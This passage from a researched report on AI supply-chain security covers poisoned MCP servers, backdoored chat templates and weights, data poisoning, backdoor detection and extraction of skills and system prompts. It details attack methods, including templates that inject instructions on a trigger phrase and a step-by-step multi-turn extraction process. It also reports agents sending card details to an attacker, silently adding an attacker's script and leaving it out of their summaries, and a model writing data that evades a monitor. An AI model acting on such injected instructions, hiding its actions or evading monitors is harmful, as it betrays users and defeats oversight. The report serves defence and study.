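Scanning tool descriptions offers limited protection. Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a simple scanner that looks for instructions, encoded text and unusual length. It caught 20 of the 45 attacks and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 descriptions from ordinary servers. Six of the false alarms came from descriptions that mentioned another tool for a good reason, such as recommending it for a different type of file. The scanner missed attacks phrased as company policy or placed in a tool's result instead of its description.

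### An email tool that copied its mail

An attacker who can change a tool's code doesn't need to influence the model. Postmark, a service for sending email from software, publishes an MCP server on GitHub. In September 2025, a developer with no connection to the company released a copy on npm under the name postmark-mcp. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added one line that put the developer's address in the BCC field of every outgoing message. Koi found the change and described the package as the first malicious MCP server seen in real use.

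postmark-mcp had the same effect as Email Skill, the malicious skill with a BCC instruction, but a model reads a skill's instruction and can refuse it. When the model called postmark-mcp to send a message, the tool added a hidden recipient, sent the message and reported success, so even a model that resisted every poisoned description would have leaked the mail.

Koi estimated that about 300 organizations were using the package and leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It called this a guess based on 1,500 downloads a week and the assumption that a fifth were in active use. According to Paubox, an email security company, the package had only 1,643 downloads in total before its removal. Some of these were probably repeat or automated downloads, so there may have been far fewer victims than Koi estimated.

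Koi also says developers had come to trust the package over 15 good versions before the harmful one appeared. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) dates the first upload to 15 September, two days before the harmful version. The small download total is consistent with that date. If the date is correct, few people can have come to depend on the package, and it benefited mainly from using Postmark's name.

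After Koi contacted the developer, the package disappeared from npm. Installed copies kept forwarding mail, so users had to uninstall the package and replace any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

### One weakness, thousands of servers

Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, also hosts many of them. An author puts the code in a GitHub repository, and Smithery builds and runs it. This saves users from running a server themselves, but many customers' credentials then pass through one company's systems.

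In June 2025, researchers at the security company GitGuardian found a way to read files from Smithery's build system. Each repository has a settings file that specifies the folder to build from, and Smithery didn't check that this folder was inside the repository. The researchers specified the folder one level above the repository, which was the home directory of the account that ran the builds. That directory contained a password-like token for Fly.io, Smithery's cloud provider.

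Smithery's build system needed that token only to store finished servers, but the token also gave control over the machines that ran them. With it, the researchers could list more than 3,000 applications, most of them hosted MCP servers, and run commands on them as an administrator. They recorded the traffic to one server and found a customer's API key for the Brave search engine in a request.

The same method could have exposed the keys that thousands of customers used for hundreds of other services. An attacker could also have sent customers prompt injections in the results of servers whose authors had done nothing wrong. GitGuardian found no evidence that anyone had done either. It reported the flaw on 13 June. Smithery replaced the exposed token the next day and finished the repair on 15 June. GitGuardian published its account in October.

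Smithery's mistake was an old and well-understood one in web software. It had such wide reach because the token had far more power than its job required, and because most of the hosted servers relied on long-lived API keys, which a thief can use until somebody cancels them.

### Approval that outlasted what the user approved

Cursor's agent can start an MCP server on the user's machine. A file in the project folder lists each server's name and the command that starts it. Programmers often share these folders, so a colleague's change to the file reaches everyone on the project. Cursor prompted each user to approve a server the first time it appeared.

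Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) showed in *CVE-2025-54136* that this approval applied to the server's name, not its command. (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalog of software flaws.) An attacker who could edit the shared project could add a harmless command, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace it with one that gave the attacker access to the colleague's machine. Every time the colleague opened the project, Cursor ran the new command without asking for approval again.

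The Check Point researchers reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fix on 29 July. Cursor now asks for approval again after any change to a server's entry, even an added space. The security company Tenable reports that nobody had exploited the flaw before Check Point disclosed it. To exploit the flaw, an attacker had to be able to edit a project that the victim used, which rules out most strangers.

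The correction protects only the text of the entry. If the entry's command runs the latest version of an npm package, the package's author can publish a harmful version without changing the entry. The entry for a remote server is mainly a web address, and the operator can change the tools behind it while the address stays the same. To catch these changes, a client has to record the package version and tool descriptions that the user approved.

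### Local and remote servers

The risks depend on whether a server runs on the user's machine or someone else's and, if it is remote, on who runs it.

| | On the user's machine | Run by the service it connects to | Run by a hosting company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | postmark-mcp | Mittwald's server | Smithery |
| Code the user can inspect | All of it, if they read the installed version | Usually none | Sometimes the author's source, but not the copy that is running |
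| Who holds the credentials | The user, often in a settings file | The service, for its own accounts | The host, for many other companies' services |
| What a breach can reach | The user's files, keys and network | The accounts of customers who connected to it | Every server on the host and its customers' keys |

A local server's biggest advantage is that users can read its code, but few do. In November 2026, the security company Apiiro reported two fake servers on GitHub that claimed to check a user's points on the cryptocurrency exchanges Lighter and Aster. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) explains that the malware started as soon as an agent launched the server. It installed a program that steals data and another that tampers with the clipboard. Approval prompts for individual tools couldn't stop the malware, because it ran before any tool was called. The attackers'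 23 wallets had received about $49,900 since February, though part of that may have come from their other repositories.

Connecting an agent to a remote server doesn't by itself let the server run code on the user's machine, but a flaw in the server can affect many customers at once. The most serious confirmed case in 2026 involved Mittwald, a German web-hosting company whose MCP server lets customers manage their accounts through an AI assistant. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) reports that an attacker exploited a flaw in the server to read the session tokens of customers who had used it. A session token keeps someone logged in, so anyone who steals one doesn't need the password. The attacker compromised 56 customer projects. The customers were using their own hosting company's official server, so choosing an operator more carefully would not have protected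 them.

Attackers are looking for servers like these. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that decoy systems set up by the security company Wiz recorded attempts to steal credentials, run commands and mine cryptocurrency. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites registries that list over 21,000 publicly reachable MCP servers. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a survey of 7,973 remote servers, 40.55% of which required no authentication. A lack of authentication is harmless for a public weather service but not for a server connected to private data.

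Some listed servers may no longer belong to the people who registered them. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports on a study by the security company OX, which examined 15,465 servers in public indexes and found no vetting by the marketplaces. Some of the servers used expired domain names. Anyone who registers such a name can respond to the agents that still connect to it. An attacker can take over an abandoned GitHub address in a similar way, but must then wait for someone to install an update.

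Credentials are a weak point in both arrangements. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) explains that MCP supports OAuth, a standard that gives a program a short-lived token with limited permissions. Many services don't support OAuth, so users give the server a permanent API key instead, often in an insecure settings file. Software flaws can also expose OAuth credentials. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) reported in September that malicious servers could redirect the login process and steal credentials from programs built with MCP's official Python library. Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 fix the flaw.

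Software makers disagree about whether tool poisoning is a flaw. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five reports to four organizations, which rejected all five. Microsoft replied that an attacker would already have to control the server, and that its documentation describes MCP servers as trusted. This is a reasonable answer for a local server, because someone who controls its code can usually read the user's files without manipulating a model. It is much weaker for a remote server, whose operator cannot read those files until a poisoned description causes the agent to send them.

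If a service already holds the user's data, using its own remote server is often better, since the user has to trust the company anyway and a stranger's local copy adds another party to trust. For a tool from an unknown author, a local copy is safer if someone reviews the code, pins the version and runs it in a sandbox. Without those precautions, a remote server is safer, because its operator still has to get the agent to send the data.

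## How can a shared model be compromised?

An agent's model can also come from a stranger. Companies that release open models, whose weights anyone can download, typically publish them at full size, and volunteers make the compressed copies that fit on ordinary computers. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) report in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that in April 2026 Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million files in GGUF, the most common format for such copies, across about 180,000 repositories.

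An attacker can tamper with three layers of a downloaded model: the file format, which may let the file run code when opened; the code and text around the weights, which control what the model reads; and the weights themselves. Checking one layer reveals little about the others.

### Files that run code

For years, most users of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, saved their models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, which can include a call to almost any Python function. The loading software follows the instructions as it reads them. An attacker who adds a call that starts a program can take over a machine as soon as someone loads the file, before the model runs. Since version 2.6, released in January 2025, PyTorch has by default allowed only a short list of approved functions, but older versions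 and other tools remain in use.

The safetensors format, developed by Hugging Face, removes the problem by leaving out instructions. A safetensors file starts with a list of the name, size and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. The loader copies the numbers into memory and has nothing to execute. The format does not protect against harmful weights, or against harmful code in another file in the same repository.

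Attackers have evaded Hugging Face's checks on pickle files. In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs described two models that opened a connection to an attacker's machine. Their author had compressed the files with a different program from the one PyTorch normally uses, and Hugging Face's pickle scanner failed to flag them. The files were also broken partway through, but the attack still worked because Python follows the instructions in order and reached the malicious ones before the fault. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a trial of the technique than a campaign. Hugging Face removed them within a day of ReversingLabs' report.

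Large scans report much higher numbers. By April 2025, the security company Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories and reported 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, or roughly one repository in 27. Like the warnings on skill marketplaces, these flags are a poor estimate of how many attackers use the site, because a scanner can flag a file for calling an unusual but harmless function.

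An attacker can also use a model hub to host malware. SecurityWeek reports that the security company Acronis found two campaigns that used Hugging Face repositories to store malicious files for multi-step infections, which ended in password stealers, trojans and other malware for Windows, Linux and Android. Acronis also investigated attacks through ClawHub, in which text written for agents led them to download malware, including the Mac stealer AMOS. It sees both as part of a shift from malicious advertising to distribution channels that people already trust. An attacker can easily combine the two methods, because a skill that fetches its "prerequisite" from a well-known model hub looks less suspicious than one that links to an unknown server.

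### Templates and loading code

Some models have a design too new for the standard loading software, so their publishers supply Python files that assemble the network. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs these files only if the user turns on a setting to confirm that they trust the code. The code then runs with the user's permissions, so it can do harm even if the weights are safe. An agent trying to get past a loading error could turn on this setting itself.

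Every conversational model also needs a chat template. An agent's software stores a conversation as a list of messages labeled by sender (the developer, the user or the model), but the model takes as input one continuous text with markers between them. The template is a small program that turns the list into this text each time the agent calls the model. It is usually written in Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops. A GGUF file contains both the template and the model's weights.

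In 2024, a flaw in llama-cpp-python, a library for running models, allowed a template to run any code on the user's machine. The library's developers fixed it, but Fogel and colleagues showed that a template restricted to ordinary text processing is still dangerous. They added fewer than ten lines to existing templates, some of which are hundreds of lines long. When the user's latest message contains a chosen phrase, the altered template inserts the attacker's instruction at the top of the system prompt, before the developer's text. Otherwise, the output is identical to the original template's, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the change.

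The researchers tried this on 18 models from seven families. In one test, the phrase was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for his son, one model correctly answered the priesthood, but it answered medicine when the phrase was added. In other tests, the model inserted an attacker's web address into its answer, or an agent carried out an attacker's task in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office and banking jobs.

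| Test | Altered template, no phrase | Altered template, with phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, average of 18 models | about 90% | 15% |
| Attacker's address shown openly | 0% | 90% |
| Attacker's address in a hidden comment | 0% | 81% |
| Attacker's address in encoded form | 0% | 67% |
| Attacker's task done in AgentDojo, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.8% or less | 68.9% |
| Attacker's task done in AgentDojo, Mistral-8B | 0.8% or less | 60.9% |
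| Attacker's task done in AgentDojo, Qwen3-8B | 0.8% or less | 19.2% |

Accuracy fell because the models followed an instruction to answer wrongly, and developers train models to follow the system prompt. The new finding is that a file from a stranger can add instructions to that prompt without the user knowing. *BadTemplate* (2026) independently tested the same idea on six open models and three closed ones. The results on closed models are stronger evidence that models follow these instructions than that the attack is practical, since developers normally keep those models' templates on their own servers.

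The damage is easier to see with agents that can act. Fogel and colleagues gave browser-use, an open-source agent that operates a web browser, a shopping task and a model with an altered template. The wording of a checkout form triggered the attack. In all four trials that reached the checkout, the agent sent the buyer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase. In a second demonstration, a developer asked the coding agent OpenHands to "make it production ready", and the agent added a script from the attacker's address to the web application it was building, without mentioning it in its summary of the changes. These are a handful of trials with cooperative models, and a model with more safety training might refuse to send card details to a stranger. It would have less reason to refuse to add the script, since many websites load outside scripts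 to count their visitors.

Common defenses against prompt injection did little because they mark or filter text from web pages and tools, while the template's instruction arrives in the system prompt. On Agent Security Bench, another set of agent tests, one defense cut the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent could then no longer complete any legitimate task. The attack usually failed on Qwen3-8B because the model concentrated on the user's task or ran out of space while reasoning, so its low score in the table doesn't show that it is safe. When the attack did succeed, the model always mentioned the hidden instruction in its written reasoning, so a developer who kept this reasoning, or the full text produced by the template, could have found the cause afterwards.

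Hugging Face's scans found nothing wrong with the altered models, because they look for known malware and unsafe code, and a template is plain text. Neither Hugging Face nor LM Studio, a program for running models at home, had committed to a fix when the paper came out. Users can protect themselves by comparing a model's template with the one its original developer published, which takes seconds with the researchers' tool. Fogel and colleagues worry that this comparison raises too many false alarms, because companies often customize templates for good reasons.

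A hub could avoid much of that problem by having people read every template. The 1.8 million GGUF files contain only 3,130 distinct templates, which would take about 520 hours to read at ten minutes each. After that, only new templates would need review. Automatic rules could help sort the templates, though an attacker can disguise the phrase to get past them.

### Backdoors in the weights

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that a model shows only when a particular input, the trigger, appears. Anyone can read a backdoor in an altered template, but one in the weights is hard to find by inspection because the weights are billions of numbers.

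*SilentCall* (2026) put a backdoor in an open model by training it on pairs of conversations. The two conversations in each pair were identical, except that one had a 2026 date in the system prompt and an extra tool call that sent out credentials. The trained agent does its job normally, but when the date is in 2026 it also steals credentials. Many agents receive the date automatically, so an attacker doesn't have to send them anything to trigger the theft. A company could test such a model throughout 2025, find nothing, and have its credentials stolen on January 1, 2026.

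The publisher of a model can train a backdoor into it. An outsider can instead poison an honest publisher's training data, for instance by posting documents on websites that the publisher will collect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of poisoned samples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as the training data grows. Researchers had assumed that the attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The study was carried out at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

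Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and a stretch of random words. Almost anyone could write 250 web pages, and that many poisoned documents were enough to teach models of every size to produce gibberish after the trigger while writing normally without it. The attack failed with 100 documents. The largest models had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and for them the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the data.

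The study leaves open whether a backdoor more useful to an attacker than one that produces gibberish would survive until a model's release. Developers train a model further after this stage to make it helpful and safe, and the researchers did not test whether the backdoor persists through a realistic version of that training. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. The researchers also poisoned the later stage itself, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to comply with dangerous requests that contained the trigger. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers raised the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

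The rule may not hold for every attack. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* reports an attack that depended on the poisoned share of the data. Mixing 2,000 poisoned examples with 3,000 clean ones worked as well as mixing 4,000 with 6,000, both 40% poisoned. That comparison is weak evidence on its own, because both sets may have contained more than enough poison.

### Clean data that strengthens the poison

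People also share datasets, and a cautious user might check one by training a small test model on it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a case where this check missed a hidden behavior, described in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told a model, Qwen3-8B, to reply only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained digits and no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on these examples alone never answered anyone in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. Trained on the mixture, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

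Longer training doesn't explain the change, because the same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, and 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4%. The researchers suggest that because the name Michael and the task of continuing a list always appear together in the poisoned data, the model can learn to link the German habit to either. It mostly links the habit to the task, which is more prominent, so the habit doesn't show up in ordinary conversations, which don't involve number lists. The clean lists show the same task without the habit, so the name is the only feature left to link it to.

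They express this in a simple statistical model. The share of the habit that shows up in ordinary conversations with the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

where p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q runs from 0 to 1 depending on how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent the training's resistance to change. They work like a imaginary examples of the task without the habit and c of the trigger without it. With the paper's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is about 3% with no clean data. It rises to 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. If the clean data is unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 3% however much there is. The constants were picked to illustrate the pattern, so the closeness to the measured 72% means little, but the formula does explain why the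 type of clean data matters.

The effect also appeared with a more worrying habit, cheating on graded tasks. The researchers trained a model on examples of such cheating, each with an open instruction in the system prompt to do whatever would pass the grading script. Developers sometimes use such prompts hoping the model will then cheat only when asked. After training on these examples alone, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time under that prompt, up from 4.3% before training. When four-fifths of the examples were clean ones with a normal prompt, the rate was 15.7% under the cheating prompt and 4.5% under the normal one. These are the highest rates reached during training, so they somewhat exaggerate the typical result.

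This is compatible with Souly and colleagues' finding that the amount of clean data hardly matters, because their later-stage experiments already contained the contrast. They always included as many dangerous requests refused without the trigger as answered with it. Clarke and colleagues worked mainly with two small language models and data made for the purpose, and nobody has reported an attacker using the method. When they removed the names from all the examples, the effect disappeared. Removing such identifying marks from datasets before combining them might therefore help, but the researchers have not tested this as a defense.

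Reviewing a model's training data doesn't guarantee that the model is safe. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had one of Anthropic's Claude models write training data that would make a small research model misbehave but would still pass a monitor similar to Anthropic's own. Claude could test its data against the monitor repeatedly, and after enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the misbehavior in fiction and role-play. An outside attacker would rarely get that many attempts against a developer's private monitor, and Anthropic also uses other defenses.

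### Looking for a hidden trigger

The best published result for finding backdoors in finished models comes from Microsoft's scanner, Trigger in the Haystack. Models tend to memorize their training data, so the scanner has the suspect model write text without a prompt and reconstructs the trigger from any pieces of the poisoned examples that appear. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), it found 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It was less reliable with backdoors that made the model write insecure code, where the output varies.

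Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none of the 13. On a hub with hundreds of thousands of models, false alarms would far outnumber real detections even at a much lower error rate. The tested models also had at most 14 billion parameters. An attacker who knows about the scanner can train a model not to reveal its trigger.

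Some backdoors leak very little. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger was an obsession with a fictional world such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model wrote without a prompt was related to the backdoor. That text stood out clearly when the researchers scored each text by comparing the suspect model with another model. However, the comparison did not reveal the trigger itself, and someone still has to think of looking at the right text.

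*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test so far, with about 800 backdoored models of up to 70 billion parameters. The defender knows which bad behavior to look for but has no training data and no clean copy of the model for comparison. Three methods that search automatically for a trigger never found the planted one. Instead, they found jailbreaks, which are odd strings that make many models misbehave, poisoned or not.

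A much simpler method, trying a long list of candidate triggers to see which one sets off the behavior, found the trigger in every model where the backdoor worked. However, the researchers had put the correct trigger on the list, along with about 24,000 random words and word fragments. A real defender could probably try every one-word trigger, since a model's vocabulary is limited. But those 24,000 entries make 576 million possible pairs, and some triggers are longer than two words, such as the benchmark's "the year is 2027". Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. They also noticed that many poisoned models became unusually easy to jailbreak in general, which could serve as a warning sign.

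It may be easier to detect a backdoor when it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes small classifiers that detect from a model's internal activity when it is about to misbehave, even if the trigger is unknown. They scored above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%, although only on models that researchers had backdoored themselves. For agents, a simpler option is to check their actions, because a hidden behavior does no damage until the agent acts. The defenses in *SilentCall* inspect the agent's tool calls, where a message to an unfamiliar server looks the same whatever triggered it.

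Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors from a model. Specialized training that targets the model's internal activity has removed them more successfully in tests, but few people who download a model could do this. For most users, the practical protection is to get the model from a developer they have reason to trust, which works only if the model's name leads to that developer's files.

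### Abandoned names

Programs usually request a model from Hugging Face by the publisher's name and the model's name, such as "examplelab/translator". If the publisher deletes its account, someone else can register the account name and upload their own model under the old model name. Programs that still request the original will then download the replacement. If a model has moved to another account and the old account has been deleted, a stranger can also take over the model's old address, as with skill repositories on GitHub.

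In 2025, Unit 42 showed that attackers could replace models offered through Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, whose catalogs let customers deploy models from Hugging Face. Unit 42 found catalog entries whose original publishers no longer existed, registered the publishers' names, and uploaded models containing a program that connected back to its researchers. When it deployed these models from the catalogs, it gained access to the cloud machines that ran them. A customer would have seen a familiar model name in the catalog of a company they trusted. Google now checks daily for orphaned models and blocks their deployment.

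Those checks don't cover the many programs and tutorials that still contain old names. Unit 42 found thousands of open-source projects, some of them well known, that fetch models by name. Their users would receive the new owner's files without any change to the code.

An agent that fetches a model by name alone is more exposed than a person who does so. A person who visits the model's page might notice that the account is a week old or that the description has changed, while an agent may download and load the files in one step. The agent may also have taken the name from an old tutorial or from training data that predates the deletion. Language models sometimes invent names too, as with the npm package react-codeshift. If the agent's code specifies the exact version as well as the name, the download fails when the original is gone, because the new owner's repository doesn't contain that version.

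## How are shared assets stolen or put to harmful use?

Bad assets can harm the people who install them, but owners of good assets can also be victims of theft. *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claw Mart, a marketplace for paid skills, advertised more than 2,000 listings and over $100,000 in earnings for their creators. That averages only about $50 per listing. Buyers there download a skill's files and can copy them, so stealing a skill takes no special technique.

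Secrecy matters more to companies that keep a skill on their own servers and sell only its results. *Daydreaming* (Tsai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) cites such services in law, medical coding and security operations, whose terms forbid reverse-engineering. Customers never receive the skill's files, but they can talk to an agent that reads them.

### Getting instructions out through conversation

A hosted agent's model has to read a skill's instructions to follow them, and it can repeat, summarize or translate anything it reads. The owner can add an instruction to keep the text secret, but that instruction is only more text in the same context, and a customer can write prompts that try to override it.

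Honest questions can also expose the same material, since customers often want to know how an agent reached a result. *SEEK* (Gui, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked a science agent to reproduce its results. The agent disclosed three program files and 2,768 characters of internal instructions.

The largest test involved custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions and share in OpenAI's GPT Store. In *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to extract the instructions of 10,000 custom GPTs and succeeded with 98.8%. They started with plain requests, then disguised the request as another task, such as a spelling check or a translation. When a GPT still refused, they asked it over several messages what it did and how, then asked for help building a similar chatbot. They were able to reconstruct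 the instructions of about half the remaining GPTs this way.

Some of the GPTs had instructions meant to prevent this, but basic requests still worked on 77.5% of those. Longer defenses that included sample attacks and a fixed refusal held up better than a simple request for secrecy. The researchers didn't have the original instructions to compare their results with, so they repeated the attacks and checked whether the answers agreed. Files that a GPT's creator uploads for it to consult can leak too, as Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025) discuss in *When GPT Spills the Tea*.

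Wang and colleagues installed find-skills, the most popular skill on skills.sh, in the coding agent OpenCode and tried to extract the skill's text from five models. With up to three tries per test, a plain request produced the complete text, word for word, in 48% of tests. Adding step-by-step reasoning to the request raised this to 72%. Each figure comes from 50 tests. The skill was public, so the agents had little reason to refuse.

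Counting only exact matches can also understate a leak. Faulty character encoding kept OpenAI's agent Codex from ever producing an exact match, but its answers to plain requests overlapped with the original by more than 99%.

Gui and colleagues tried to extract 40 skills from eight services for scientific research. All eight leaked at least one skill, and four leaked every tested skill in response to a single direct request. Another service, Biomni, resisted single requests but leaked all six of its skills to an automated attacker that was allowed 20 rounds and needed 5.7 on average. An attack counted as successful if it scored at least 0.7 out of 1, so the extracted text was not always an exact copy.

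Most of the skills described as "protected" in the study were not well-kept secrets. Five of the eight services are open source, and two of the others, Biomni and SciencePal, make the text of their skills available elsewhere in their interfaces. The results are therefore better evidence of how agents behave by default than of how well a determined owner can hide a skill.

### Why refusing is not enough

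An owner's defense has to stop every attempt, because a thief needs to succeed only once. If a defense stopped 95% of attempts and the attempts were independent, a thief who tried 20 times would have about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

A thief can learn from each answer, so real attempts are not independent. SEEK, the attack program that Gui and colleagues built, saves whatever a service reveals and uses it in later questions, even after starting a new conversation. In one case, the first answer gave only a short description of a skill and the names of three methods it used. Questions about the headings in the skill's file then produced two conflicting descriptions, so the program asked which was correct. In the fifth round, it used these details to ask the agent to verify the complete file, and the agent returned all of it.

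Owners can try to block suspicious requests, tell the model to refuse them, or filter its answers. Wang and colleagues' request filter caught all 120 of their attacks and blocked none of 120 harmless requests. But a language model wrote both sets, and an outside attacker might word requests differently. Their best set of defensive instructions prevented exact copies but still revealed much of the meaning. An answer filter that looks for copied text has a similar weakness, since a thief can ask for a translation.

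Gui and colleagues gave one service, OpenScience, a confidentiality policy that required the agent to check each answer before sending it. The policy stopped all three of their simpler extraction methods, but SEEK still extracted one of the six skills, in the 11th round.

Keeping the skill out of the customer-facing agent's context is more reliable. ClawBio, another of the services, has a mode in which the agent sees only short descriptions of the available tasks and calls a fixed function to run them. The three simpler methods extracted nothing from this mode, although the researchers did not try SEEK on it. The agent can no longer adapt the procedure to an unusual request, so this approach best suits fixed workflows.

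### Rebuilding a skill from its results

A customer can also copy what a skill does without seeing its text. Suppose a security company's agent uses a skill to decide which alerts an analyst should review, and a customer suspects that the skill has a particular numerical cutoff. The customer can submit an alert with exactly that value and see what the agent decides.

Tsai and colleagues automated this method. Their program, Daydreaming, proposes several versions of the hidden rules and designs tasks on which those versions would give different results. It keeps the versions that match the service's answers and writes a new skill from them. Every request is ordinary paid work, so a filter that looks for attempts to extract instructions has nothing to detect.

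In one study, researchers tried to copy seven skills from agents running on three models, using about 32 requests per skill. They measured how much each copy improved another agent's performance on intermediate checks. The copies produced between 35.8% and 86.8% of the original skills' improvement, depending on which model ran the agent they were copied from.

The higher figure comes from the service that ran on the model Kimi K3. The table shows how often an agent fully completed each of the five test tasks with no skill, with the copies made from that service, and with the original skills.

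| Task | No skill | Copy | Original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein expression analysis | 57% | 100% | 71% |
| Airport planning | 0% | 0% | 29% |
| Purchase planning | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Network intrusion detection | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Software dependency audit | 0% | 71% | 14% |
| Average | 31% | 54% | 63% |

The average combines very different results. The copies did better than the originals on two tasks but never completed the intrusion task, which the originals completed every time. That task is the closest to the security company's service, so a copy can fail at the work customers pay for. The percentages appear to come from only seven runs per task, which makes the smaller differences unreliable.

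Copying is easier when a service shows its agent's working steps. For the service running on Claude Opus 5, seeing the agent's tool calls raised the recovered improvement from 71.6% to 87.0%. In *Agent Skills Matter*, Geng, He and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the same task twice, once with an instruction not to use its skills, and inferred the hidden procedure from the differences in its working steps. The resulting skills raised success rates by an average of 6.88 percentage points compared with using no skill. A provider could hide the steps, but customers use them to check the agent's work and correct its mistakes.

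### Copying or imitating a model

A model can output the text of a skill in its context but not its own weights, so a thief who wants the weights normally has to get the stored files, for example by breaking into a server or bribing an employee. The thief then has an exact copy, which they can run without the owner's knowledge and train further, including to remove its safety training. Because an open model's weights are published, its owner has only the license for protection.

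A competitor can also send a model many questions and train another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The competitor needs only a customer account, but usually has to send far more requests than the 32 or so that Daydreaming needed for a skill. The new model has different weights and imitates the original best on the kinds of questions the competitor asked.

Secure storage prevents the theft of weights but not distillation, which an owner might notice from an unusual volume of requests. Neither secure storage nor monitoring request volume prevents a customer from extracting a skill in a short conversation.

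### Keys left in published skills

Publishers sometimes leak credentials by accident. Holzbauer and colleagues found 12 working credentials among 238,180 skills, or about one per 20,000 skills. They suggest the number is low because most skills are on GitHub, where developers know that strangers can read their files. The count leaves out expired keys, and the researchers could test only some types of key.

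A stranger with a key to an AI service can run their own requests at the publisher's expense. Some of the 12 credentials were for databases, and these might let a stranger read or change stored records, depending on the account's permissions. That could harm the publisher's customers, even those who had never heard of the skill.

Publishers can catch most such mistakes by running a secret scanner on the whole folder before uploading it. Scanners look for the patterns that companies use in their keys, and some check whether a key still works. Example files and test scripts need scanning too, because people often paste in a real key while testing. It is safer to keep the key outside the folder and have the script read it from the user's settings.

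If a key leaks, the publisher should cancel it first and clean up the files afterwards. Deleting the key from the latest version doesn't remove it from the repository's history or from copies that other people have made.

### Assistants and skills made for harm

Malicious skills work against the people who install them. Other assets do what their users want, and the harm falls on someone else.

In *GPTRACKER*, Shen, Shen and colleagues looked for such assets in the GPT Store. Between March and October 2024, they collected 755,297 custom GPTs and identified 2,051, or about one in 370, that openly violated OpenAI's policies. A language model scored each GPT's name, description and suggested opening questions. Two researchers then reviewed the 3,166 highest-scoring GPTs and counted only those they both considered violations.

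This method misses GPTs that hide their purpose. In a separate search, the researchers found links to malicious websites in 446 GPTs, some of which posed as legitimate services such as trading platforms.

The violations varied widely in seriousness. The largest categories were illegal activity (710 GPTs), fraud (544) and economic harm (338). Many GPTs in the fraud category disguised AI-written text to evade detectors, as did the most popular violator, which had about 300,000 conversations. The economic harm category included sports betting advice. The total is therefore a better measure of how well OpenAI enforced its rules than of how many dangerous assistants it hosted. OpenAI removed 1,316 of the first 1,804 reported GPTs within two weeks.

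Most of these assistants could only talk, and in tests, 73.5% of conversations with them used no tools. But the GPTs that called outside services answered more of the inappropriate questions, and a skill can give an agent even more power to act.

In *HarmfulSkillBench*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues studied openly harmful skills on ClawHub and skills.rest, including skills for cyberattacks, scams, privacy violations and sexual content. According to a summary of the paper, models refuse harmful requests much less often when working with such a skill. This may be because the skill presents the task as a routine procedure. If so, a harmful skill gives its user both the know-how and an agent that is less likely to refuse.

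### The same skill in different hands

Security-testing skills are harder to judge. A skill might tell an agent how to find the computers on a network, test them for weak passwords and log in wherever it can. A hired tester and a criminal would run the same commands, and a reviewer can't tell from the skill whether the network's owner has agreed to the test.

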